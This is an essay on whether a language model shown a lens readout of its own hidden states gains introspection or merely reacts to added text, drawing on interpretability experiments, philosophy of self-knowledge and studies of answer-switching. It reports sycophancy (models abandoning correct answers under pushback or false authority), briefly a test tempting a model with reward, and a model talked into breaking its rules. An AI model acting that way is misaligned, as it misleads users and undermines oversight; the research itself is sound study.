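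To test whether these tokens matter, the team subtracted the tokens' directions from the hidden states. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun on "beat". In one example with the directions subtracted, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across 50 responses to each of six prompts involving puns, rhymes or wordplay, the team found that the subtraction made the model less likely to recognise the kind of text it was given.

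This evidence is suggestive but preliminary. The team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent. Subtracting the directions at a single position did not work, and the milder intervention of removing them from the hidden state had little effect. According to the review itself, the tokens may only indicate confusion. Most of the examples also concern the type of text rather than the sense of one word.

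Still, a similar token in the readout for "bank" would be a good reason not to treat "river" as the model's final interpretation. The absence of such a token would be much weaker evidence that the interpretation is final, especially if the model's vocabulary has no single token for "what does this mean".

### Represented, used and settled

Someone who looks at the list and says that the model "was thinking of a river" could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence: that the hidden state represented the riverside sense, that the model used this sense to produce its answer, or that this was its settled reading of the sentence.

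The user needs comparisons to show that the state represented the riverside sense. They could apply the tool to "bank" in "They fished from the bank" and in "They robbed the bank". If "river" ranks high in the first and low in the second, the readout may be tracking the sense of the word, or just the topic of fishing. The user should therefore also check "boat" in "They fished from the boat". If "river" appears there too, finding it at "bank" is weak evidence of a riverside sense. Repeating this with other sentences and nearby layers would help rule out noise.

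A word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Claude can continue a passage of fixed-width text and break the lines at about the right column, which requires some measure of line length, yet no numbers appear in the readout. When Anthropic's researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear.

To show that the model used the riverside sense, someone has to change the model's internal states and check whether its output changes. The global workspace paper illustrates why with eight passages, including one in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez.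 But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

For "bank", the equivalent test would be to swap "river" with "money" in the hidden states before any readout has entered the prompt, and see whether the first answer changes. Swapping unrelated words at the same strength would show whether any disturbance has this effect. The test would also need to rule out that the swap is just pushing the model to say "riverside". Anthropic's researchers addressed this problem in their tests of multi-step reasoning by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

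Even a successful intervention doesn't show that the model settled on a particular sense, because a model can use a concept in order to avoid it. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Across 63 items, removing the direction for the implied concept (here, "France") from the earlier middle layers made Claude roughly five times as likely to give the implied answer by mistake. The removal had little effect on whether Claude could name the implied answer when asked to. Claude was apparently using the concept of France to rule it out as an answer. Similarly, "river" could help a model reject the riverside reading of "bank" and answer "financial institution".

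The best evidence that the model had settled on one reading of "They met at the bank at noon" would be consistent answers to different questions about the full sentence. The user could ask the model to translate it into French, which has separate words for a financial bank ("banque") and a riverbank ("rive"), or ask whether a cashier is likely to work there. If the answers agree, and swapping the sense changes all of them together, it is reasonable to conclude that the model had settled on a reading. If they disagree, there may be no settled reading, which would be understandable for such a vague sentence.

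By this standard, the model's first answer is better evidence of its settled reading than the list is. The model gave that answer after processing the whole sentence and the question, while the list came from a state computed before the model had finished processing either.

### Interpreting the list

A model that receives "river, shore, water, money" therefore has to interpret "river" as a sense of the word, a related topic or a likely continuation. It can use the sentence, what it has learned about English, and anything it has learned about how lenses work, but another reader can use the same information.

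Anthropic's researchers have tested a reader of this kind. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an investigator, to assess 18 claims about what was going on inside the model in six earlier Opus 4.6 transcripts. The investigator could request the top 25 lens words at any token. They told it to treat these words as a "bag of ideas" and look for themes. On four of the six transcripts, it scored about as well as an investigator that received prose explanations from a natural language autoencoder.

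The investigator that had the lens readouts did worse on a transcript of the test in which a reward tempts the model to give an even number. It scored 4.5 out of 10, while the investigator that had the explanations scored 10. The readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered suggestive but inconclusive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lens, because the researchers took the correct answers from earlier work with autoencoders.

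The investigator learned a good deal from the lists even though it had not taken part in the conversations it was judging. Because it was the same model, having similar associations may have helped it, but the researchers who interpreted readouts by hand for the paper's case studies did not have that advantage.

A person or a different model could also conclude from the sentence and the four words that "bank" meant the riverside. The original model could have an advantage only if it used the direct route as well.

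## What would make the second answer a use of self-knowledge

In the "bank" example, the user asked what "bank" means in a sentence. A model can change its answer to that question without learning or claiming anything about itself. The user didn't ask how the model first read the word, so "the riverside" isn't a self-report, and we can't tell from that answer whether self-knowledge played a part.

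### A question about the word and a question about the model

If self-knowledge produced the change, the model would have to reason roughly that its hidden state at "bank" pointed towards a river, that its hidden state is a good guide to what a word means, and that "bank" therefore probably means the riverside. The second step is weak. A person who learns that they briefly pictured a river on reading "They met at the bank at noon" has no good reason to conclude that anyone met by a river. The model's first answer was based on more evidence, because it took in the whole sentence. A model with very good self-knowledge might accept that the list was accurate and still answer "financial institution".

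The reasoning works better if the model wrote the sentence and the user wants to know what it meant by "bank", because what a writer had in mind is relevant to what the writer meant. If someone else wrote the sentence, the readout is at most indirect evidence about the meaning.

If the user asks about the model directly, the tense of the question matters. People can often answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true, a procedure that *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes to the philosopher Alex Byrne. A model could answer "How do you take 'bank'?" in the same way, by rereading the sentence with the list now in its context. It could then correctly report its current reading without examining any internal state. This method doesn't work for "How did you take 'bank'?", because rereading the sentence now doesn't show how the model took it before.

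It is therefore worth asking the model both what the word means and how it first processed the word. A model that replied "It means a financial institution, although my early processing leaned towards a river" would be answering the two questions separately. If both answers shift towards the river after the model sees the list, the added text is the simpler explanation. Even the quoted reply wouldn't show where the model got the information about its early processing, because the list contains it.

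Suppose the user asks about the earlier processing and the model replies, "While processing 'bank', I was representing a river." (This is a weaker claim than "I took it to mean the riverside", which the model's first answer is evidence against.) Researchers have proposed several standards for when such a report counts as introspection, and those standards lead to different conclusions about this one.

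### Accurate, and caused by the state it describes

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose the least demanding standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* Under their "lightweight" definition, a model introspects when it correctly describes one of its own internal states or mechanisms and that state or mechanism helped cause the description.

They illustrate it with two examples from Google's Gemini models. When they asked for a poem about elephants and an account of the creative process, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It can't do that, and the account most likely imitates how human writers describe their work, so it doesn't count as introspection. The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Nobody tells the model its temperature. At a high setting, Gemini answered a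 request for a sentence about elephants with one about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents". It then noted the odd imagery and concluded that its temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the style from which Gemini drew its conclusion.

The report about the river can pass in the same way. If the readout is accurate, the hidden state determined the list, and the list led to the report. The text in this chain doesn't disqualify the report, because the chain in the temperature example also included text.

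Comșa and Shanahan doubt that a report about something earlier in a conversation is always a report by one entity about itself, because any model could receive the history of another model's conversation and carry on as if it had been the speaker. They therefore had Gemini write and reflect within a single response. A readout that arrives in a later turn is the kind of case they were trying to avoid.

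The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish have a similarly liberal definition of introspection, but they hold that scientists who form beliefs about their own mental states by applying a theory to brain images are not introspecting (quoted in Zakharova, *Missing the Subject*). A model that interprets a lens readout is in much the same position.

It is easy to check whether a report is accurate if the state is known, but harder to check whether the state caused it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that meet both conditions, and they looked for signs of the causal one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character's choices followed five hidden weights for attributes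 such as noise and price:

utility = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

Each x is a product attribute rescaled from 0 to 1, and each p is a randomly generated weight that the model was never shown. In separate conversations, the model was asked to state the weights.

Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions were more similar in the accurate reporters, averaging 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the less accurate ones (1 would mean identical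 patterns).

This is reasonable evidence that the accurate reporters used some of the same representations for both tasks. But the setting was narrow, and the preferences were stored by training, whereas the hidden state at "bank" is momentary. A similar measurement on the "bank" example could show whether the report about the river depends at all on the earlier hidden states or only on the four pasted words.

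### Better than an outsider could do

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to the lightweight definition with an example that closely resembles a displayed readout. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person says they have a fever. Their report is accurate and their body temperature caused it, but intuitively they haven't introspected.

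Song and colleagues propose that a process is introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it at the same computational cost or less:

reliability of the model's process > reliability of any outsider's process that costs no more

The outsider has no special knowledge of the situation. Cost here means the amount of computation, so slower hardware makes no difference. The model's process doesn't have to be perfect, only better than the alternatives. Song and colleagues are also willing to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, but "representing a river" is not that low-level.

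They tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models, varying the temperature and the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and none did better than chance. Reports this inaccurate would probably not meet even the lightweight standard.

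The report about the river fails Song and colleagues' standard, because another model that receives the sentence and the list of four words can conclude, with no more computation, that the first model had represented a river. A fair comparison gives the list to both models or to neither, because the first model also got it from outside.

### Why a displayed readout fails internality

The injection tests described in the Quanta article come from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which sets out four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. It must be internal, meaning that the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through text the model has produced. It must also derive from a metacognitive representation,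 meaning that the model represents something about its own state before or while it gives the description.

As Lindsey worded it, the internality criterion rules out self-descriptions that a model infers from its own earlier outputs, as when it notices from its strange replies that someone has talked it into breaking its rules. The same reasoning applies to a tool's readout, though the model didn't produce it. If a model can infer a description of itself from text in the conversation, giving that description doesn't demonstrate inner awareness.

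In the "bank" example, the user could paste in "river, shore, water, money" when the hidden state has nothing to do with rivers, or "loan, cashier, vault" when it does point towards a river. A model that relies on the list will report a river in the first case and money in the second, and will be wrong both times. Its report is grounded in the hidden state only when the tool is accurate and the user is honest.

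The method itself causes this failure, because displaying a readout takes information out of the network and returns it as words, which the internality criterion rules out. A more complete readout makes the problem worse because it leaves less for the model to add. Part of the reply could still meet the criterion, but only if nobody could infer that part from the text. Lindsey's own experiments avoid the problem because the model never receives the injected concept in words.

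The metacognitive criterion also rules out true self-reports that a model makes without first recognising its own state. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love", which completes a true report. A readout can have the same effect. If the word "river" appears in the readout, the model becomes more likely to write "river", and it can take the rest of its sentence from the user's question.

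The model could instead read the user's explanation of where the list came from, represent the fact that one of its states pointed towards a river, and report that fact. Its reply might be the same either way. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate such representations, even for injected concepts. They provide indirect evidence because the model is asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, and a push towards the word "love" can't directly produce a "yes".

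### A state about another state

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, which is their version of privileged access. It must also come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of something about another of the model's states.

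They argue that privileged access isn't enough because a language model uses its hidden states for everything it does. It uses them to classify the sentiment of a film review, and nobody calls that introspection. Similarly, if adding a vector always made a hidden state unusually large, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a state exceeded some size would detect tampering reliably. But the rule would only be checking size, and it need not represent the tampering as something that happened to the model.

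They compare the second condition with reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A displayed readout similarly gives a model, from outside, a usable description of a value it has computed. The text route may well produce second-order representations, just as reading a medical report gives a person thoughts about their own blood, but it can't supply privileged access. The size detector does have access to the state, but nothing in it is about the state.

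The paper offers no direct test of the second condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. It suggests that the evidence would be stronger if the supposed representation responded to all the cases it is meant to cover, if the model used it for purposes such as hedging an answer, and if what it represents could be separated from the cue that triggers it. For the readout, the cue is the word "river" in the prompt. If the model says the same about its processing when "river" appears in the prompt for an unrelated reason, it is responding to the cue.

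| Standard | What a self-report needs | Verdict on "While processing 'bank', I was representing a river", inferred from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link from the state to the report | Passes if the readout is accurate, with some doubt because it concerns an earlier turn |
| Song and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider can get at the same cost or less | Fails, because anyone with the list can infer the same |
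| Lindsey | Accuracy, grounding, internality and a metacognitive representation | Fails internality, but could meet the other criteria |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Privileged access and second-order computation | Fails privileged access; second-order computation is possible but hard to show |

If the model also used the direct route, the three failures might be only partial. They would still apply to everything in the report that the model could have taken from the list.

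### Privileged compared with whom?

The idea of information "beyond what the input provides" is less clear than it sounds. Unless someone tampers with them, a model's hidden states depend only on its weights W (the numbers it learned in training) and the tokens x it has received so far:

h = F(W, x)

Randomness in the choice of tokens doesn't change this, because each chosen token becomes part of x. Anyone who has the weights and the text can run the model again and get the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors. Privileged access therefore only makes sense relative to an observer with particular knowledge and computing power.

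Researchers have chosen different observers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines "strict privileged access" relative to someone who knows only the model's input and output texts. The model has this access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but the observer can't reliably do so. On this definition, pasting a readout into the prompt removes the privilege, because the observer can then read whatever the model might have known privately about "river".

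Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used other language models as the observers. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, up to the tenth, without writing any reasoning first. Across their tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But an outsider with access to the model could let it write ten words and read the last one. That would be more reliable but take more computation, so whether self-prediction counts as introspection depends on how much computation the observer is allowed to use.

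The choice of observer also matters for fictitious characters like those of Atkinson and colleagues. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that, in an earlier study with the same design, an observer could work out the hidden weights by collecting many of the model's choices, but not from within a single conversation. The researchers themselves measured the learned weights this way.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. In one study it cites, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour did. In another, on grammar, models' stated judgements of sentences matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

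In the "bank" example, the model should be compared with an observer who has the sentence and the list, because the model has both as text. Any remaining advantage for the model would be easier access to its internal states. The states from "bank" are already in its cache, whereas an outsider would have to obtain the weights, run the model and apply a tool such as the Jacobian lens. This is an advantage only if the model can use those states to describe itself.

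### Self-knowledge by inference

The verdicts in the table are about introspection. Self-knowledge could be broader, since the person with the thermometer does learn that they have a fever. If the model correctly concludes from an accurate list that it had represented a river, it is natural to say that it has learned something about itself, even though anyone else could have learned it the same way.

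Some philosophers and psychologists think much of human self-knowledge is like this. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people learn about their own minds in much the same ways as they learn about other people's, and usually know their own better only because they have more evidence. In the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from observing their own behavior, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own thoughts through the same processes of inference they use to attribute thoughts to others. Comșa and Shanahan place their lightweight definition in this tradition.

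On these views, people have less direct access to their own minds than they suppose, so it would be unfair to demand such access from a language model. Psychologists have found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. This is fairly good evidence that people infer why they acted as they did, but much weaker evidence that they infer simpler things, such as that they are in pain.

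Even if self-knowledge can come from inference, the model in the "bank" example would still have to make an inference about itself. If "river" in the prompt merely makes "riverside" more likely, there is no such inference, and Ryle, Bem and Carruthers give no reason to call the result self-knowledge. Ryle also allowed that people have an advantage in knowing themselves, because over the years they have seen a great deal about themselves that others haven't. The model lacks this advantage, since anyone can read its whole conversation.

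The philosopher Herbert Feigl discussed an imaginary device, the autocerebroscope, that shows people their own brain activity as it happens. It resembles a displayed readout more closely than the thermometer does. His essay, Feigl (1967), *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, first appeared in 1958 and concerns how experiences relate to brain states.

Someone who watches the autocerebroscope's screen while in pain has both the pain and the picture, so they can learn which pattern goes with the pain and notice if the machine shows the wrong one. A neurologist standing beside them would have only the picture. Feigl makes a related point about an ordinary medical examination, where the doctor can test for pain objectively but the patient can report it from direct experience.

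If a model can use its cached states to judge whether its readout fits, it is like the patient, who has something to compare the scan with. If it relies on the readout alone, it is like a neurologist who happens to be looking at their own scan. The neurologist can still learn something real, but a colleague could learn the same thing from the same scan. Showing a model its readout doesn't put it in either position, because the readout provides only the equivalent of the scan.

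### Someone represented a river, but who?

Zakharova argues that language models' self-reports aren't introspection even when they are accurate. The main argument here concerns what philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. People can mistake anxiety for hunger. But if they judge by how they feel, they can't be right that somebody is hungry and wrong only about who it is. As the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker observed, a person who feels hungry never has to wonder whether somebody else is the hungry one.

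Whether a judgement has this immunity depends on the information behind it. Feeling an arm move gives a person information only about their own arm, whereas an arm seen moving in a mirror could be someone else's. Zakharova points out that when a model judges its temperature from a piece of text, the text would support the same judgement about any system that might have written it. It makes sense to ask whether the text is the model's own, so the judgement isn't immune, and Zakharova concludes that it isn't introspective.

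The argument applies even more clearly to a readout. The question "Somebody's processing of 'bank' pointed towards a river, but was it mine?" makes sense, because the user could have pasted in a list from another model or mixed up two files. The model has only the user's claim that the list describes its own processing, and it can't confirm that claim from the four words in the list.

The direct route might leave less room for this kind of mistake, because the cache normally contains only states from the current conversation. Someone could still load a cache from another conversation or inject a concept. Philosophers have discussed similar cases, such as apparent memories that come from another person's past. Gareth Evans held that these aren't genuine memories, so they don't show that judgements from genuine memory lack immunity to such mistakes. One could say the same about a tampered cache,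 but it would then be hard to draw conclusions about ordinary introspection from experiments that rely on tampering.

Zakharova raises another objection, which would also apply to the direct route. Introspection takes time and needs a subject who lasts from the original state to the report, but the only continuity Zakharova finds in a language model is a written record of the conversation, which the model reads at each step. The cache complicates this objection because it also carries over internal states that never appeared as text. But a fresh run over the same text would produce the same states, so a critic can reply that the cache is just a faster way of reading the record.

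The argument from misidentification gives a good reason not to call the inference from a readout introspection, if immunity to misidentification is essential to introspection, which philosophers still debate. It doesn't rule out the model gaining self-knowledge this way. Patients learn about their own health from blood tests that are theirs, even though a laboratory can send them someone else's by mistake.

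### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker each time he went round the aisle, but he never caught up with anyone. Then he realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart. Perry notes that he had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but hadn't believed that he himself was making one.

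In the lecture notes *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Sider asks what changed in Perry's beliefs at that moment. Something must have changed, because Perry stopped following the trail. Before then, he could have worked out facts about the shopper, such as which aisles they had visited and roughly how much sugar they had lost. Those facts would have been about himself, but they wouldn't have made him look in his own cart. Perry concluded that a belief expressed with "I" can't always be replaced by one that describes the same person in other words. Not all philosophers agree, but Perry was still defending the point decades later in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022).

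A model can reason about a readout as Perry reasoned about the shopper. It might conclude that "the model that produced this list was representing a river". That conclusion could be true and well supported by the list even if the model didn't realise that it was the model in question. To recognise the readout as its own, it would have to take the further step of concluding "I was representing a river".

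Perry took that step by inference, from the thickening trail and the shopper he couldn't catch. Nothing about the sugar felt like his own, and he could have been mistaken if another customer had a torn sack too. So recognising oneself doesn't require introspection or immunity to misidentification. A model could in principle recognise a readout as its own without either, but it would need some evidence that the readout came from its own processing.

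In the "bank" example, the user tells the model where the list came from, as if a shop assistant had told Perry, "It's your sack." People can learn about themselves from what others tell them, so this doesn't rule out self-knowledge. But the word "I" in the model's reply is poor evidence of recognition, because the user's "you" makes "I" the natural way to answer. A different model given the same transcript would probably also say "I", and it would be wrong.

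It is also unclear whether "I" in the second answer refers to the model. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, points out that models learn mostly from text that people wrote, in which "I" almost never refers to the model. Facts about its own states don't help a model predict how a stranger's Reddit comment will continue after "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". The essay argues that a model might treat the assistant in a chat the same way, as another character whose words it has to predict. "I was representing a river" would then be a plausible line for the assistant, given the list, even if the model had not connected it with its own hidden states.

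Perry's behaviour changed when he realised that the sack was his, but a similar change in the model might not show self-knowledge. Suppose that the model had translated the sentence into French earlier in the conversation, and after seeing the readout it goes back and checks its translation. That would be sensible on learning that its own early processing had leaned towards the river meaning. But another model that took over the conversation at that point, and believed that it had written the translation, might do the same.

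## How added text changes an answer without any self-knowledge

A model's answer depends on probabilities that it computes from all the text so far. In the "bank" example, the first answer comes from

p(answer | question)

which means the probability of an answer given the question. The second answer comes from

p(answer | question, first answer, readout)

where the readout includes the four words and the user's account of where they came from. These two distributions can differ whatever the added text is about. The simpler explanation says that the readout made "riverside" more probable in ways that don't depend on the text being about the model, or on its being true.

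A single changed answer may be due to chance. If the probability of "riverside" stayed at 0.20 throughout, two independent answers would still disagree 32% of the time. Researchers therefore compare probabilities, or the rates of each answer over many runs.

### Two meanings of "distributional shift"

Calling the readout's effect a "distributional shift" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean that the distribution over answers changes because the prompt has changed, which happens whenever a user adds an ordinary sentence. In machine learning, it more often means that the input is unlike the model's training data, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict.

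The readout can easily cause the first kind of shift, but whether it causes the second is less certain. Four English words are not unusual, but training data probably contains few lists of lens tokens, including fragments such as "vah", that are presented as coming from the middle layers of the model reading them.

Even ordinary text can change an answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different texts before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the score for "Berlin" changed. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8, although it doesn't mention Germany. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The word "Calculator", their example of random text, lowered it by only 0.2.

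Kukreja and colleagues traced part of this interference to a small set of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. With the irrelevant sentence present, these heads added content related to computers and drew less on the question. Blocking about ten heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four other tasks. In the "bank" example, words about rivers could similarly weaken support for "financial institution" without being evidence against it.

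### The listed words as hints

A word that has already appeared in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They gave five models a factual question, with and without a short text before it, and compared the probabilities of words from that text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the change as

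Δ log p(w) = log p(w | context, question) − log p(w | question)

where w is a word in the added context. Niu and colleagues found that the change was positive on average even when the context was a single random word. The probability of the word often rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

Most of these words started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so even a hundredfold increase usually left them unlikely. A similar increase matters more for an answer that was already plausible, such as "riverside". The effect also depends on what the added text means. False statements in the context raised the probability of their words more than true ones did, and related context could help a model understand an ambiguous question. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when a sentence saying that the primary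 language in Russia is Russian came first.

The words "river, shore, water" could settle the meaning of "bank" in the same way. The model would sensibly be using them as clues to how the user wants the sentence read, and would not need to examine its own hidden states.

Naming an answer outright has a large effect. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added "I think the answer is [X]" to an objection that told the model it was wrong. This raised the share of replies that matched the user's suggestion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. The list in the "bank" example comes close to naming an answer.

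### Being asked again

A repeated question can suggest that the first answer was wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, an early test of how models respond to a challenge. A model classified an item, the user challenged its answer, and the model answered again. Across ten models and seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. The most damaging wording of the challenge lowered performance almost three times as much as the least damaging. The models were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones, so the changes had some connection with how uncertain the model was.

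They still tend to do more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers under pushback, but replaced only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers with correct ones. (There are many ways to become wrong and only one way to become right, so the two rates are not directly comparable.)

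To isolate the effect of the challenge, researchers need to know what the model would have done without it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without the challenging line, and in both versions the user asked again for a final answer. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replays, many of them about whether an action in a short story was wrong.

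Without a challenge, the models mostly kept their answers. They changed them less often than they would have if they had answered again without seeing the first answer. Repeating the question is therefore unlikely to explain a large shift in current models on its own.

The effect of a challenge depended on its content. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user expressed hesitant doubt, the increase was 4.7 points. Doubt had the larger effect on Claude Haiku 4.5, with an increase of 21.7 points, compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion. Across the models, susceptibility to opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to doubts. A readout that favours the riverside might act as an opinion or a doubt, because it suggests an answer and conflicts with the one the model gave.

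Huang and Zhang also asked each model every moral question 21 times beforehand to find out how settled its answer was. Both kinds of challenge had larger effects on questions where the model's answers were divided than on questions where all 21 agreed, by 39.7 points for the opinion and 36.5 for the doubt. By their measure, a model that answers "riverside" 20% of the time would count as divided. Almost any added text could therefore have a large effect on a model's answer about an ambiguous sentence such as "They met at the bank at noon."

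### Showing or hiding the first answer

The added text also includes the first answer, which makes the model more likely to keep the financial reading. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured the strength of this influence. Gemma 3 12B was asked to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed its original answer or replaced it with "xx". The model also received invented advice attributed to another model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. Each of 2,000 questions appeared in 36 versions.

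Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the original answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed its answer when the original was visible and there was no advice.

Gemma also gave too much weight to contradiction. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate how far its confidence should have moved, given its initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. With the original answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, but supporting advice only 1.1 times as far. So a readout that seems to contradict the model's first answer may have too much influence, although seeing that answer partly offsets this.

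In another version, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the original answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% of the time when it was visible, so showing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own answer, not merely from seeing an earlier one.

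This shows that labelling a text as the model's own or someone else's can change what the model does. The prompt supplied the label, so Gemma did not have to recognise the answer as its own. If a readout has more effect when it is labelled "yours" than when it is labelled "another model's", the model has responded to a claim about itself, but it may not have checked whether the claim is true.

### Text presented as a measurement

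The user in the "bank" example says that a tool computed the list, which may give the list more authority than an opinion. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how much models defer to sources presented as authoritative. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly and added "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", with a wrong answer in place of X. The added sentence made seven of the eight models, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, switch to the wrong answer on 45–88% of the questions.

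A "verified" source influenced the five open models more than a tentative suggestion of the same wrong answer, so the effect depended on how authoritative the note sounded. Most of the eight models also deferred more to the source than to a user who claimed to be an expert.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for this deference in the hidden states. They found one direction associated with endorsement by a source and another with endorsement by a user. In three open models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by about 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the user direction had a much smaller effect on those prompts. The models therefore seem to process a claim differently depending on who makes it, and the origin of a readout may affect the answer through a similar mechanism.

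Tools can mislead even strong models. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that, when given corrupted search results, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 no longer correctly answered 33.3% to 40.0% of the questions they had got right without the search tool.

A lens readout probably influences a model less than these figures suggest. The false sources gave complete answers to factual questions, where looking something up is usually a good idea. A list of words from a middle layer gives no explicit answer, and the model might reasonably doubt its relevance.

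### Extra tokens and an odd format

Added text also lets the model do more computation before it answers, because later tokens can use the results computed at each added token. If the user repeats the whole sentence with the question, the model processes "bank" a second time with "at noon" already in its context. It might then interpret the sentence better, whatever the readout contains.

A model can also write out its working when it answers a second time. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems that involved tracking two counters through many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed numerical working in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70–91% under four of the six civil challenges. Between 84.6% and 94.1% of the replies with working ended with the correct answer. When the user confidently stated the opposite answer, almost all of the changed answers came in replies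 where the model had recalculated.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer under the same opposing opinion in 98% of the replies where it showed no working, and it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A model can therefore change its answer because it has recalculated or because it has deferred to the opinion, and we can't tell which just from how often it changes its answer.

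A prompt's form can affect the answer, as can its content. Many tests include an instruction to reply in a fixed format, such as a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 questions that both models had answered correctly, the move made Qwen2.5-3B yield to the objection 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions, so position may not explain the whole effect.

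The form of a yes-or-no question can also affect the answer. Huang and Zhang asked for the same judgement in two opposite ways, for example "was the action wrong?" and "was the action acceptable?" A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of them. Under pressure, the models leaned towards "no" for both wordings. On the arithmetic problems, the combined rate of "yes" fell by 13.5 points when the user confidently disagreed. If a user shows a model the readout and asks "Does 'bank' mean a financial institution?", the model might therefore answer "no" partly because of the question's form.

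None of these experiments used a lens readout, so we can't infer from them how much an odd list of tokens would affect an answer. But their results do suggest that comparing a first answer in one format with a second answer in another is risky.

### The shift inside the model

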